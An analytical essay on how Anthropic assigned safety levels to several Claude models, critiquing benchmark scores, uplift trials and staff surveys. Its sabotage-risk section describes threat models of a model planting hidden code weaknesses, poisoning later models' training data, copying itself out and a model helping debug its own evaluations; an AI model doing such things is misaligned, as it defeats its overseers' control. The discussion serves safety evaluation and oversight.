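Anthropic wrote that because Haiku 4.5 belongs to "a smaller class of model", the company ran ASL-3 rule-out tests to choose the level. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had prepared the ASL-3 safeguards in advance, so the tests mattered mostly for whether the model needed anything more. For Haiku 4.5, it set out to show that ASL-2 was enough. It still had to show this through the tests, since version 2.2 of the policy has no exemption for small models.

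A model's size gives a reasonable first estimate of its capability, but that estimate quickly goes out of date. Anthropic said Haiku 4.5 matched Sonnet 4 on coding, computer use and agent tasks, a claim still on its product page, *Claude Haiku 5.5*. Sonnet 4 had been the company's new mid-sized model less than five months earlier.

Anthropic also used Sonnet 4 as the reference point for Haiku 4.5's safety level. In May it had ruled out Sonnet 4 needing ASL-3, partly on early results from a trial with human participants. Anthropic had extended ASL-3 to Sonnet 4.5 by comparing it with the Opus models, and it now used a similar comparison to justify the lower level for Haiku 4.5, which seemed no more capable than Sonnet 4. Without further evidence, that comparison is enough only if Haiku 4.5 is no better than Sonnet 4 at anything relevant to the threat, and Haiku 4.5 did better on some tests.

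### The scores

Anthropic tested several snapshots of Haiku 4.5, including some without refusal training, and published the results of the snapshot that scored highest on most tests. The difference between that snapshot and the released version was not statistically significant. Publishing one snapshot's results is slightly less cautious than the method for Sonnet 4.5, which counted a high score from any snapshot.

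The table gives the results beside the threshold Anthropic had set for each test. A score at or above the threshold cannot count towards a rule-out. Most of the Opus 4.1 scores come from earlier system cards, and only its score on the first virology task comes from the Haiku card.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Haiku 4.5 (ASL-2) | Sonnet 4 (ASL-2) | Opus 4.1 (ASL-3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench: laboratory protocols | Human level on all four LAB-Bench parts | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
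| LAB-Bench: DNA sequences | Same | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| LAB-Bench: cloning | Same | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| LAB-Bench: reading figures | Same | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified, hard problems | 50% | 36.6% | 36.7% | 43.8% |

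In its summary, Anthropic said Haiku 4.5 scored "clearly below" Sonnet 4 on three of its five biology tests, counting LAB-Bench as one test. That description fits the second long-form virology task, where the gap is very large. It fits the virology questions less well, because the gap is four points and Anthropic gave no margin of error. It hardly fits LAB-Bench, where Haiku 4.5 was two to five points behind on three parts but nine points ahead on the fourth, averaging 0.57 to Sonnet 4's 0.58.

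Haiku 4.5 solved an average of 16.45 of 45 hard SWE-bench problems, nearly the same share as Sonnet 4, which solved 15.4 of 42. These problems test autonomy rather than weapons capabilities, and are used to check for the checkpoint before AI R&D-4. In May, Anthropic had also tested for this checkpoint with a data-cleaning task written by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI capabilities. Sonnet 4 beat the cutoff on 8 of 29 attempts, enough for Anthropic to declare the test saturated. The autonomy rule-out for Haiku 4.5 therefore rests on the hard SWE-bench problems alone.

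Haiku 4.5 was clearly weaker than Sonnet 4 on other tests. It solved 15 of 32 challenges from Cybench, a set of professional-level hacking exercises, while Sonnet 4 solved 22, although the policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic also ran its tests for ASL-4 and reported that Haiku 4.5 scored clearly below Sonnet 4 on all of them, but did not give the scores.

### The results that pointed the other way

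The more important of the two biology results Anthropic singled out was the first long-form virology task, where Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.60. Anthropic said that Haiku 4.5 was still well below Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. It attributed Haiku 4.5's lead over Sonnet 4 to the part of the task that deals with sequences, and noted that Haiku 4.5 had done very badly on the corresponding part of the second task. It concluded that the model "was not robustly capable" at sequence design.

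The first reply is weak because Haiku 4.5 scored closer on this task to Opus 4.1, which had ASL-3 safeguards, than to Sonnet 4, which did not. It was 9 points below Opus 4.1 and 16 points above Sonnet 4. Its score of 0.76 was also close to the 0.80 that counts towards a rule-in. Sonnet 4 had also been between the two cutoffs in May, but with lower scores.

The second reply is better, because the two tasks test related skills and a model that truly had the skill should do reasonably well on both. How strong it is depends on how Anthropic combines the scores for each task's two parts, sequence and protocol. The published totals are very close to the product of the two part-scores.

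| | Sequence part | Protocol part | Product | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Task 1, Sonnet 4 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Task 2, Haiku 4.5 | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Task 2, Sonnet 4 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Because the two parts' scores are multiplied, a low score on one pulls down the total however high the other is. Haiku 4.5 got 0.17 on the second task while scoring slightly higher than Sonnet 4 on the protocol part. Multiplying makes sense if a person would need the model's help with everything, but it is too lenient if they could do part of the work without it. Haiku 4.5's sequence scores are also strange, at 0.87 on one task and 0.19 on the other. Anthropic did not say what went wrong in the second task, or whether the published scores came from a snapshot without refusal training. It later blamed refusals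 for part of a much smaller drop by Opus 4.1 on the same task.

The other awkward result came from the test on evading DNA order screening, which has five criteria. Sonnet 4 already scored at or near the maximum on four of them. On the fifth, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.50, higher than the 0.42 of the much larger Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic answered that Haiku 4.5 still did not pass this criterion reliably. That reply is fair, because the test's threshold requires a complete, working design, and a score of 0.50 on one criterion falls short of that.

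Anthropic judged that these tests, "taken in aggregate", were sufficient to rule out ASL-3. That conclusion depends on a judgement about how far one very low score offsets a fairly high one, rather than on a simple comparison showing Haiku 4.5 below a model already cleared.

### Can the scores be compared across system cards?

The results on LAB-Bench's protocol questions are probably a smaller problem for Anthropic than they appear. Sonnet 4 has the highest score in the table at 0.74, and Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.1 both scored 0.69. Anthropic's August addendum, *Claude 4.1 System Card*, reports a score of 0.68 for Opus 4. If all four figures were comparable, the two ASL-2 models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, would have done at least as well as the two ASL-3 models, and the test would not help determine which level a model needed.

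The LAB-Bench scores in the Haiku 4.5 card and the August addendum are probably not comparable and should not be put in one ranking. In May, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 did better than every other model it tested on these questions, including Sonnet 4. A six-point lead for Sonnet 4 contradicts that result unless something about the test changed in between. Anthropic put ten worked examples in the prompt when it ran LAB-Bench for the Haiku card, but the August addendum doesn't give the number of examples, which can change a model's score.

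The long-form virology tasks have a milder version of the same problem. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635 in the May card but 0.60 and 0.58 in the October card. A shift of about five points in the same model is as large as most of the LAB-Bench gaps between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4. Comparing those two models within the October card is safer, since Anthropic presented their scores side by side for that purpose. The Opus 4.1 scores are reliable enough to show that it did much better on the second virology task, but not to support conclusions based on differences of a few points.

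### How strong the rule-out is

Anthropic used only automated tests for Haiku 4.5. Before release, it ran no uplift trial, sessions with outside experts, or testing by government partners, because it did not consider Haiku 4.5 a frontier model. Automated tests are suitable for ruling out the need for ASL-3 only when the scores are low.

Several of Haiku 4.5's scores were not low. The virology questions with images test the troubleshooting of laboratory work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* recounts that the experts whose scores Anthropic used to set its threshold had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities. Haiku 4.5 still beat their average, so the only support this result gives to a rule-out is that the model scored slightly below Sonnet 4. Haiku 4.5 also exceeded the threshold on the first long-form virology task, which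 leaves the second as the only biology result clearly below a published numerical threshold.

Anthropic stated that Haiku 4.5 was "well below ASL-3 thresholds across all domains of concern," but its scores support only the claim that it was about as capable as Sonnet 4 in biology, stronger in a few places and much weaker in one. The conclusion that it was well below the threshold therefore depends on evidence about Sonnet 4, including the May trial, which provides the only evidence from human participants.

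Anthropic's claim to customers about CBRN weapons also covers more than the published testing, because the Haiku 4.5 system card reports results only for biology. A small model that was ordinary in biology seems unlikely to be unusually dangerous in the other fields, but Anthropic published no test results to support this.

I still think the decision was probably right, in the sense that Haiku 4.5 was not meaningfully more dangerous than a model Anthropic had been selling under ASL-2 for five months.

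The case for a human trial was weaker for Claude Haiku 4.5 than for a larger model, and the worst outcome was another model like Sonnet 4 at a lower price. But the evidence does not leave much of the margin for error that the policy calls for.

### What the lower level changed

The main difference for users was the classifiers, which ASL-2 does not require. Haiku 4.5 users were less likely to trigger a false alarm, and someone with bad intentions mainly faced the model's refusals, backed by the ordinary misuse detection that ASL-2 requires.

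Haiku 4.5 gave harmless responses to 99.38% of plainly forbidden requests, about the same as Sonnet 4.5, and wrongly refused only 0.02% of innocent ones, down from 4.26% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Its lapses were mostly on scientific subjects such as biological and radiological weapons. It occasionally assumed that the user had an academic purpose and answered in general terms where Haiku 3.5 had refused outright. Anthropic judged that the answers were not nearly detailed enough to be harmful and said it was working on the behaviour. Under ASL-3, classifiers would have provided a second check on such answers.

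Anthropic also tested conversations of up to 15 turns, which are closer to the long exchanges that worried its biosecurity advisers. Haiku 4.5 failed in at most 5% of cases in every category, while Haiku 3.5 had failed in up to 25% of cases in some. Haiku 4.5 was also better at detecting when users strayed from the legitimate purpose they had claimed.

Anthropic listed the ASL-2 Standard for Haiku 4.5 as a whole and did not say whether the stronger weight security it had built for Opus 4 also covered the smaller model. Some of those controls, such as the list of approved software on company computers, protect everything on the network, so Haiku 4.5 probably benefited from them. The limits on outgoing traffic may help less, because a smaller model's weights take less time to copy out.

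### The next small model

Anthropic released its next Haiku model, Claude Haiku 5.5, on 7 October 2026, almost a year after Haiku 4.5, according to CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO*. The company did not put it at the lower level. Anthropic treats Haiku 5.5 as meeting CB-1, the threshold in its rewritten policy for significantly helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The model therefore has automated filters against requests for help making such weapons, and the same chemical and biological safeguards as the larger Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

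As it had the year before, Anthropic used only automated tests, because Haiku 5.5 was not at the frontier, and compared the model with larger ones. On four tests related to CB-1, Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as or higher than Sonnet 5 and lower than Opus 5. The outcome differed because Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 already had the stronger safeguards, so scoring close to them was a reason to apply the safeguards. The year before, scoring close to Sonnet 4 had been a reason to leave them off.

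By the release of Haiku 5.5, being small no longer exempted a Claude model from the stronger safeguards. This does not mean that Anthropic regretted its decision on Haiku 4.5, because the new model was far more capable. Haiku 5.5 scored 72.4% on a test of computer use, compared with 15.7% for Haiku 4.5, according to company figures in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model*.

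The safeguards on Haiku 5.5 are still lighter than those on Anthropic's strongest models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Haiku 5.5, its third AI model in a month*, they allow biology research questions and limit requests that the company thinks likely to cause harm. Claude Opus 5.5 has broader limits that also restrict some legitimate biology research. Haiku 5.5 is also the first Haiku with built-in safeguards for a narrow set of high-risk cybersecurity requests. These block penetration testing, the authorised probing of a system for weaknesses, but permit more defensive work than Sonnet 5.5's safeguards do.

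Anthropic says that Haiku 5.5 costs about 75% less to run than Haiku 4.5 on average, so the savings more than offset any extra cost of the stronger safeguards, including the filters.

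## November 2025 to February 2026: with Claude Opus 4.5 the question becomes ASL-4

Anthropic released three more models under version 2.2 of its policy, all with ASL-3 safeguards: Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February. By then nobody seriously disputed ASL-3 for the larger models. Most of Anthropic's testing and nearly all of its argument concerned whether they needed ASL-4, which it had not yet specified.

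### How ASL-3 stopped needing an argument

Anthropic ran a comprehensive assessment of Opus 4.5, which it had skipped for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and explained in the system card that the model's strong results across many tests had warranted one. Anthropic justified ASL-3 in about two sentences of the card, writing that Opus 4.5 had beaten Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 on both long-form virology tasks and on parts of the DNA screening test, and had matched them elsewhere.

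One of those claims is wrong. Opus 4.5 scored 0.912 on the second virology task, above Sonnet 4.5's 0.88, but 0.845 on the first, below Sonnet 4.5's 0.89. The error did not change the result, since both scores are above the 0.80 that counts towards a rule-in, but it suggests that the comparison mattered little. In May, Anthropic had run a trial on acquiring biological weapons and a round of expert probing aimed specifically at ASL-3. In November, it aimed every exercise with human participants at ASL-4.

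Anthropic had called the ASL-3 safeguards on Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 a "precautionary, provisional action". In the Opus 4.5 card's chapters on the release decision and the policy's tests, it used neither adjective for ASL-3 and wrote instead that it had applied the protections "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities". It used the same phrase for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic did not find that the models had crossed CBRN-3, the threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training, though that phrase sounds like such a finding. Its formal determinations for all three models cover only AI R&D-4 and CBRN-4. The company had dropped the word "precautionary" without settling whether the models had crossed CBRN-3, the question that had made the step a precaution. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran its remaining ASL-3 tests "mostly for comparison with previous models".

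### The AI R&D-4 tests run out

Until November, Anthropic had ruled out AI R&D-4, the full automation of a junior researcher's job, mainly with automated tasks. Opus 4.5 "roughly reached" the scores that Anthropic had set for easily ruling it out, and Opus 4.6 scored about the same or better on most of the tasks.

| Test | Score that ends the easy rule-out | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
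| Speeding up a small piece of heavily used code, best run | 100× | 252× | 190× (427× with experimental software around the model) |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 16.5× | 34× |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, complex tests | 90% | 69.4% | 65.8% |
| Scaled-down versions of Anthropic's research projects | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.612 |
| Hard SWE-bench Verified problems (a check for an earlier checkpoint) | 22.5 of 45 | 21 | 21.2 |

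Anthropic took some comfort from Opus 4.5 having "just barely" reached these marks. That was true of the research projects, where Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0.514 two months earlier, but Opus 4.5 beat the expert mark on the training task four times over and more than doubled the required speedup on the code task. Anthropic concluded that most of its first suite could no longer rule anything out.

The better argument is that the tests consist of short, well-defined tasks, while a junior researcher also has to choose what to try next, keep a project going for weeks and work with colleagues. Anthropic believed that Opus 4.5 would fail at all of this, though it thought that models with very good scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and organises its work) might not be far from the threshold. It is sensible to read "fully automate" as including this longer work, but Anthropic had no test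 of it and had to get its evidence elsewhere.

### What 18 heavy users thought

Anthropic recruited 18 of its own technical staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code. Each spent more than two hours trying Opus 4.5 on their own AI research and development tasks, kept notes and transcripts, and estimated how much the model raised their productivity. Anthropic also asked them whether the model could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher. The survey would support ruling that out if fewer than half answered yes and the median productivity boost was below threefold.

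None of the 18 thought the model had crossed the threshold, and their median estimate was a 100% gain. Two called the model a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with serious caveats. Participants consistently found that it excelled at well-specified tasks but lacked a human employee's grasp of the overall goal. Most would rather have given up Opus 4.5 than Claude Code, which suggests that much of the gain came from the tool.

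The unanimous answer is some evidence, because these people were well placed to notice a model that could do a junior colleague's job. But the rule for interpreting the answers was lenient. The survey would still have counted towards a rule-out if eight of the 18 had called the model a full replacement, even though eight such answers from expert users would have been strong evidence that it had crossed the line or nearly had. The productivity half of the rule also depends on the choice of average. The mean gain was 220%, or 3.2 times the original output, which is above the threefold line.

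The survey was also poorly suited to testing the main reason for thinking that Opus 4.5 fell short, because nobody can find out in a couple of hours whether a model stays coherent over several weeks. Participants who already used the model heavily may have had more to go on, but they were judging from impressions, and they all worked for Anthropic, which wanted to release it.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 staff and changed the sample to include people from general research channels and infrastructure roles, reasoning that the heaviest users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. It also changed the question, asking whether three months of better scaffolding and tools would, with more than 50% probability, make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. The new question fits the policy better because a rule-out has to allow for improvement after training.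 But this time Anthropic set no threshold for the answers in advance.

Eleven respondents said that such a replacement was unlikely, three said that it was likely, and two said that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the last five, almost a third of the sample, because several of them had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one. It reported that each had either been judging a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it summarised the result as 0 of 16. Following up was reasonable, but Anthropic reported no similar check on the 11 who had at first said that replacement was unlikely, and some of them may have misread the question too.

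Anthropic had stronger evidence from its own daily work, where Opus 4.6 failed a significant number of real research and development tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. However, one experimental scaffold raised the model's best result on the code task to 427×, past the 300× that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work, so better tools might bring out abilities that the standard tests missed. Anthropic called this rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said that it was in a "gray zone".

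Outside readers mostly accepted the ASL-3 conclusion but disliked how Anthropic reached it. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought ASL-3 was the right level for the model, but objected that Anthropic could no longer use its rule-out tests and had relied on a survey of employees instead. thezvi concluded that the decision-making system had broken down, though every other developer's was worse. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that ruling out ASL-4 autonomy was becoming untenable.

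### Sabotage risk reports

Anthropic had already arranged in November to stop depending on this judgement. At AI R&D-4, the policy requires ASL-3 security and a written case on misaligned goals. Opus 4.5 already had the security but lacked the written case. Anthropic had published such a case for Opus 4, called a sabotage risk report, and believed that it would meet the requirement for that model.

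Anthropic therefore committed to writing such a report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. This would keep it in compliance with the policy whether or not a model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, and it no longer expected its tests for the threshold to be "load-bearing". In *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, thezvi took this to mean that Anthropic would in practice treat future models as ASL-4 on autonomy.

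The commitment did not cover Opus 4.5 itself. Anthropic ran a preliminary alignment audit, found less misaligned behaviour than in any other recent frontier model, and said it could make at least as strong a case for Opus 4.5 as it had for Opus 4, but it did not write that case. The survey therefore mattered most for Opus 4.5, because the model's scores had reached the rule-out thresholds and it had no report of its own.

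Opus 4.6 was the first model under the new commitment. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, which came out on 10 February 2026, defines sabotage as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, on its own initiative, in ways that raise the risk of a later catastrophe. Harm in which people play the central part, such as weapons misuse, falls outside it. The argument rests on four claims:

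1. Models trained by Anthropic's current methods are unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursue consistently across situations.
2. Anthropic's tests, its monitoring of early use and outside testing found no such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from those tests.
4. Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason in hidden ways or to carry out complex long-term plans, so it would struggle to do anything ambitious and harmful under Anthropic's monitoring and security.

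Anthropic then works through eight ways a model could commit sabotage, including planting hidden weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data of later models and copying itself out of the company. It puts the overall risk at "very low but not negligible". It is less confident about a model that takes on a dangerous goal only in certain situations, because the case against this possibility depends more on which situations the tests cover.

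The first claim rests largely on experience. Anthropic had deployed Opus 4.5 and its predecessors widely, saw no warning signs of consistent bad goals, and built Opus 4.6 in a similar way. It admits that this argument would not apply to every future model. It also asked Opus 4.5 to score its training environments from 0 to 100 for how strongly they might encourage a model to seek power. No environment scored above 18, apart from a few where the scoring failed to run.

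Under time pressure, Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations, and it disclosed this as a risk it was monitoring. It judged the risk small, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals in the model. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* calls this reasoning circular, since the model that helped look for dangerous goals may have them. The objection is fair, but it doesn't cover all of Anthropic's case, which also draws on outside testing and on how earlier models behaved in use. Opus 4.6 could not have influenced that evidence in this way.

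The commitment still requires a difficult judgement about capability, but moves it into the report. The third and fourth claims hold only while a model is poor at long, complex projects, and AI R&D-4 mostly means being good at them. As a model approaches that threshold, the written case gets harder to make, and a developer that never determines where the model stands may not notice how much its case has weakened.

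The arrangement also works for only one threshold. AI R&D-5, the threshold for a model that dramatically speeds up AI progress, requires at least ASL-4 security, and Anthropic had not worked out the other safeguards in enough detail to commit to them.

### CBRN-4: the virology trial

Anthropic's most direct evidence on CBRN-4, which concerns help to a state's weapons programme, was an uplift trial designed by Deloitte. Experts with PhD-level training wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Some had the model's help, and a control group had only the internet. Graders scored each protocol and counted its critical failures, out of a possible 18. Any one of these would probably make the protocol useless.

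Before the trial, Anthropic registered two results that it would treat as an important signal of rising capability: people with the model scoring more than twice as well as the control group, and the same people averaging fewer than 4.5 critical failures, or 25%. The table includes the figures from the Opus 4.6 card, which differ for Opus 4.5.

| Participants with help from | Sonnet 3.7 | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
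|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, November card | 0.403 | 0.498 | 0.668 | – |
| Mean score, February card | – | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Critical failures, November card | 9.57 | 8.36 | 5.8 | – |
| Critical failures, February card | – | 8.4 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Score relative to the control group | 1.32× | 1.82× | 1.97× | – |

Opus 4.5 missed both signals, the first very narrowly. The published figures imply that the control group scored about 0.34, so the group using Opus 4.5 would have reached twofold uplift with a mean score about 0.01 higher. Anthropic's written account does not give the number of participants, but in a trial of people writing protocols over a few days, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is almost certainly too small to be meaningful.

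It is harder to tell how much Opus 4.5 improved on Opus 4. Participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial, so Anthropic compared each group with its own controls. Uplift measured as a ratio of scores rose only from 1.82 to 1.97, which suggests a small improvement. Measured as a difference in points, it rose by half, from about 0.22 to 0.33, which suggests a fairly large one.

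Anthropic considered its two signals very conservative because a protocol with four critical failures would satisfy the second but probably still not work. Success at writing a protocol may also be weak evidence of the ability to carry it out. These are good reasons to doubt that Opus 4.5 could bring an ordinary team up to world-class level, but weaker reasons to think it is far from doing so, since a state programme has laboratories and time to find and correct mistakes.

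Anthropic's other evidence suggested a mild increase in capability. In an exercise like the one in May, a bioengineering and biosecurity expert spent two days discussing biological weapons design with the model. The expert found that Opus 4.5, unlike earlier models, produced some creative and credible ideas for enhanced threats, and that it made fewer critical errors. Anthropic called this a "preliminary early warning sign". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, also tested the model during a one-week window, but the card does not report CAISI's results separately.

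In the automated tests, Opus 4.5 scored 0.732 on a set of basic bioinformatics tasks, compared with 0.623 for experts with relevant PhDs. It stayed below the rule-out mark on three of six harder tasks in computational biology, as Sonnet 4.5 had.

Anthropic determined that Opus 4.5 did not cross CBRN-4, but admitted that the rule-out was "less clear" than it would like. It attributed much of the uncertainty to its own limited understanding of who the attackers would be, which abilities they lacked and how test results translated into real danger. Its understanding was limited partly because the relevant information is restricted. Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic much more confidently judged current models to be "significantly far away" from the threshold, which is hard to reconcile with that admission. In February, it changed "significantly far away" to "short of".

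### CBRN-4 in February

Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was its first model to pass the lower threshold on all six computational biology tasks, and that it also beat the human experts on a newer set of biology problems. The automated tests could therefore no longer help rule out ASL-4, and Anthropic had to depend on people to do so.

In the virology trial, participants with Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than those with Opus 4.5, although they had three days rather than four. After further analysis and advice from experts, Anthropic also lowered the trial's threshold from fewer than 4.5 critical failures to fewer than 1.8, or 10%. This makes it easier for a model to stay ruled out, but it did not change the result, because 6.6 failures is above both thresholds. The stricter figure is also arguably closer to a protocol that someone could use. However, the February account omits the twofold criterion,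 which Opus 4.5 had nearly met. Anthropic also did not explain why the Opus 4.5 group's score had fallen from 0.668 to 0.61 since November.

In a new trial of creativity, Anthropic split 20 molecular biologists with PhDs into a group with the model and a group with only the internet. Participants had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on novel biological workflows. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but the graders generally did not find any plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Opus 4.6 was not significantly better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic had said in advance that it would look for both a significant difference between the groups and at least some participants who fully succeeded, and the second condition was clearly not met.

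Anthropic also had more than a dozen experts probe Opus 4.6, compared with one for Opus 4.5 in November. They generally found it useful for summarising literature and producing ideas quickly, but overconfident, prone to inventing citations and poor at telling good ideas from implausible ones. This is better evidence than Anthropic had for Opus 4.5, and it makes the finding that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the CBRN-4 threshold fairly believable. Anthropic still repeated that the rule-out was less clear than it would like, and said the margin for future rule-outs was narrowing.

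### Sonnet 4.6 takes its level from Opus 4.6

Sonnet 4.6 got only the preliminary assessment. Anthropic found that the model was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4.6, released less than two weeks earlier, so it ran only automated tests and set the model's safety level by comparison with that larger model. Anthropic had used the same reasoning to extend ASL-3 from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, but now it also used it for a riskier purpose, to conclude that a weaker model did not need ASL-4.

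The comparison is good, but Anthropic overstated it by writing that Sonnet 4.6 performed below earlier models in all its CBRN evaluations. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.84 on the first virology task, ahead of Opus 4.6's 0.79, and 0.593 on the creative biology questions, ahead of Opus 4.5's 0.524. The computational biology tasks, which bear more directly on CBRN-4, do support the conclusion. Sonnet 4.6 passed the lower mark on only three of the six, while Opus 4.6 passed all six.

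Anthropic also wrote that Sonnet 4.6 scored above its ASL-3 rule-in thresholds on all three relevant tests. This overstates the result on the DNA screening test, where the model managed only 3 of 10 designs. Anthropic still drew no conclusion about CBRN-3, saying only that Sonnet 4.6 would probably help such attackers about as much as its predecessors did.

On AI R&D-4, Anthropic placed Sonnet 4.6 in the same "gray zone" as Opus 4.6 and said it had "proactively implemented" the measures for the threshold. It did not write a full sabotage report, because that commitment covers only frontier models and Sonnet 4.6 was not one. Instead, it argued in a short analysis that the case for Opus 4.6 also applied to Sonnet 4.6, a generally weaker model with similar training and the same monitoring.

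### Two responses to an unclear rule-out

In May 2025, Anthropic moved Opus 4 up to ASL-3 because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help described in the CBRN-3 threshold. In November, it considered its rule-out of CBRN-4 for Opus 4.5 unclear, but kept the safeguards at ASL-3.

The two decisions can be reconciled formally, because in November Anthropic did at least determine that the model had not crossed the threshold. The evidence also differed. Both the expert testers and the novice trial had given Anthropic reason to worry in May, whereas in November experts with Opus 4.5 still averaged almost six errors, any one of which would probably have ruined the work.

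The November finding is nevertheless weaker than the policy's standard, which calls for distance from the threshold. "Does not cross", like "has not surpassed" in May, leaves out that distance, and Anthropic offered little evidence of it. Anthropic said it was uncertain because it did not understand the threat well, which also counts against the decision. If a developer must show that a model is safe enough for the lower safeguards, not knowing what the danger consists of should make that harder to show.

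The other difference is that the ASL-3 protections were ready in May, so applying them was relatively easy, whereas Anthropic had not specified ASL-4 in November. If it had said that it could not rule out CBRN-4, it would have had to hold the model back or adopt interim measures giving the same assurance as the unspecified standard. Anthropic does not give this as a reason, and nothing public shows that it affected the decision.

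Anthropic's treatment of AI R&D-4 still makes this explanation plausible. There, too, Anthropic could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and it met the threshold's requirements anyway. It described this as a "cautious approach", similar to the one it had taken to CBRN-3 with Opus 4. The requirements were ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and a report of a kind it had written before. In the same card, its doubts about CBRN-4 were only somewhat milder, but it added no safeguards for the higher level. Across the three cases, Anthropic acted on its doubt when the safeguards were within reach and otherwise promised more work on threat models, tests and safeguards.

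The rule about doubt protected people only up to the level of safeguards Anthropic had already built. That may well have been defensible for Opus 4.5, since Anthropic could not apply a precaution nobody had designed, and withholding the model over a risk it thought it had probably ruled out would have been a large sacrifice. thezvi had called keeping Opus 4.5 at ASL-3 a "non-trivial decision", and in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* judged that the February decision was correct but that the process was not on track to reliably get the right answer for Opus 5.

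## What studies with people show about the ASL-3 threshold

Anthropic left open whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3, the threshold for significantly helping novices towards a biological weapon. Automated tests cannot answer this alone, because the threshold concerns what a person can do with a model's help. Several studies have compared novices with and without language models. The models helped a good deal with written plans and with problems solved at a computer, but made little measurable difference in a laboratory. These results make it less likely that Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3 than the evidence of May 2025 suggested, but they do not settle the question.

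### Planning on paper

In the small human trial behind the May 2025 decision, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had Claude with safeguards removed and research tools available. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

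| Group | Average score | Uplift (ratio to the internet-only group) |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70× |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53× |

Sonnet 3.7 had reached 1.53× under the same rubric. All the participants, with or without a model, made critical errors.

Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that uplift of 5× or more (or "raw uplift" of at least 0.8) would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8×, so applying the rule strictly would have cleared it, but Anthropic judged the result too close to 2.8× to rule out that the model had reached the ASL-3 threshold. That was sensible, because the average of a ten-person control group can easily be off by 2.5 percentage points. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score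 would have meant uplift of exactly 2.8×.

No result in this trial could have reached the upper mark. The control group averaged 25%, so even a perfect score would have meant uplift of only 4×, or 0.75 if "raw uplift" means the difference between the two averages. The trial could therefore clear a model or leave it in doubt, but it could not show that a model had crossed the threshold.

The figure for Sonnet 4 is also uncertain, because Anthropic tested an earlier snapshot that was probably less capable than the released model. Anthropic planned more testing and did not expect the outcome to change. It later relied on the comparison with Sonnet 4 to keep Haiku 4.5 at ASL-2, so the uncertainty affects that decision too.

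Anthropic considered written trials much weaker evidence than a real attempt, which also takes hands-on skill, materials and persistence, but it kept roughly the same thresholds to be conservative.

### Problems solved at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested a wider range of skills. The team, mostly from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, recruited 10 people without a science or engineering background and 47 with one. Participants worked through eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets the experts answered.

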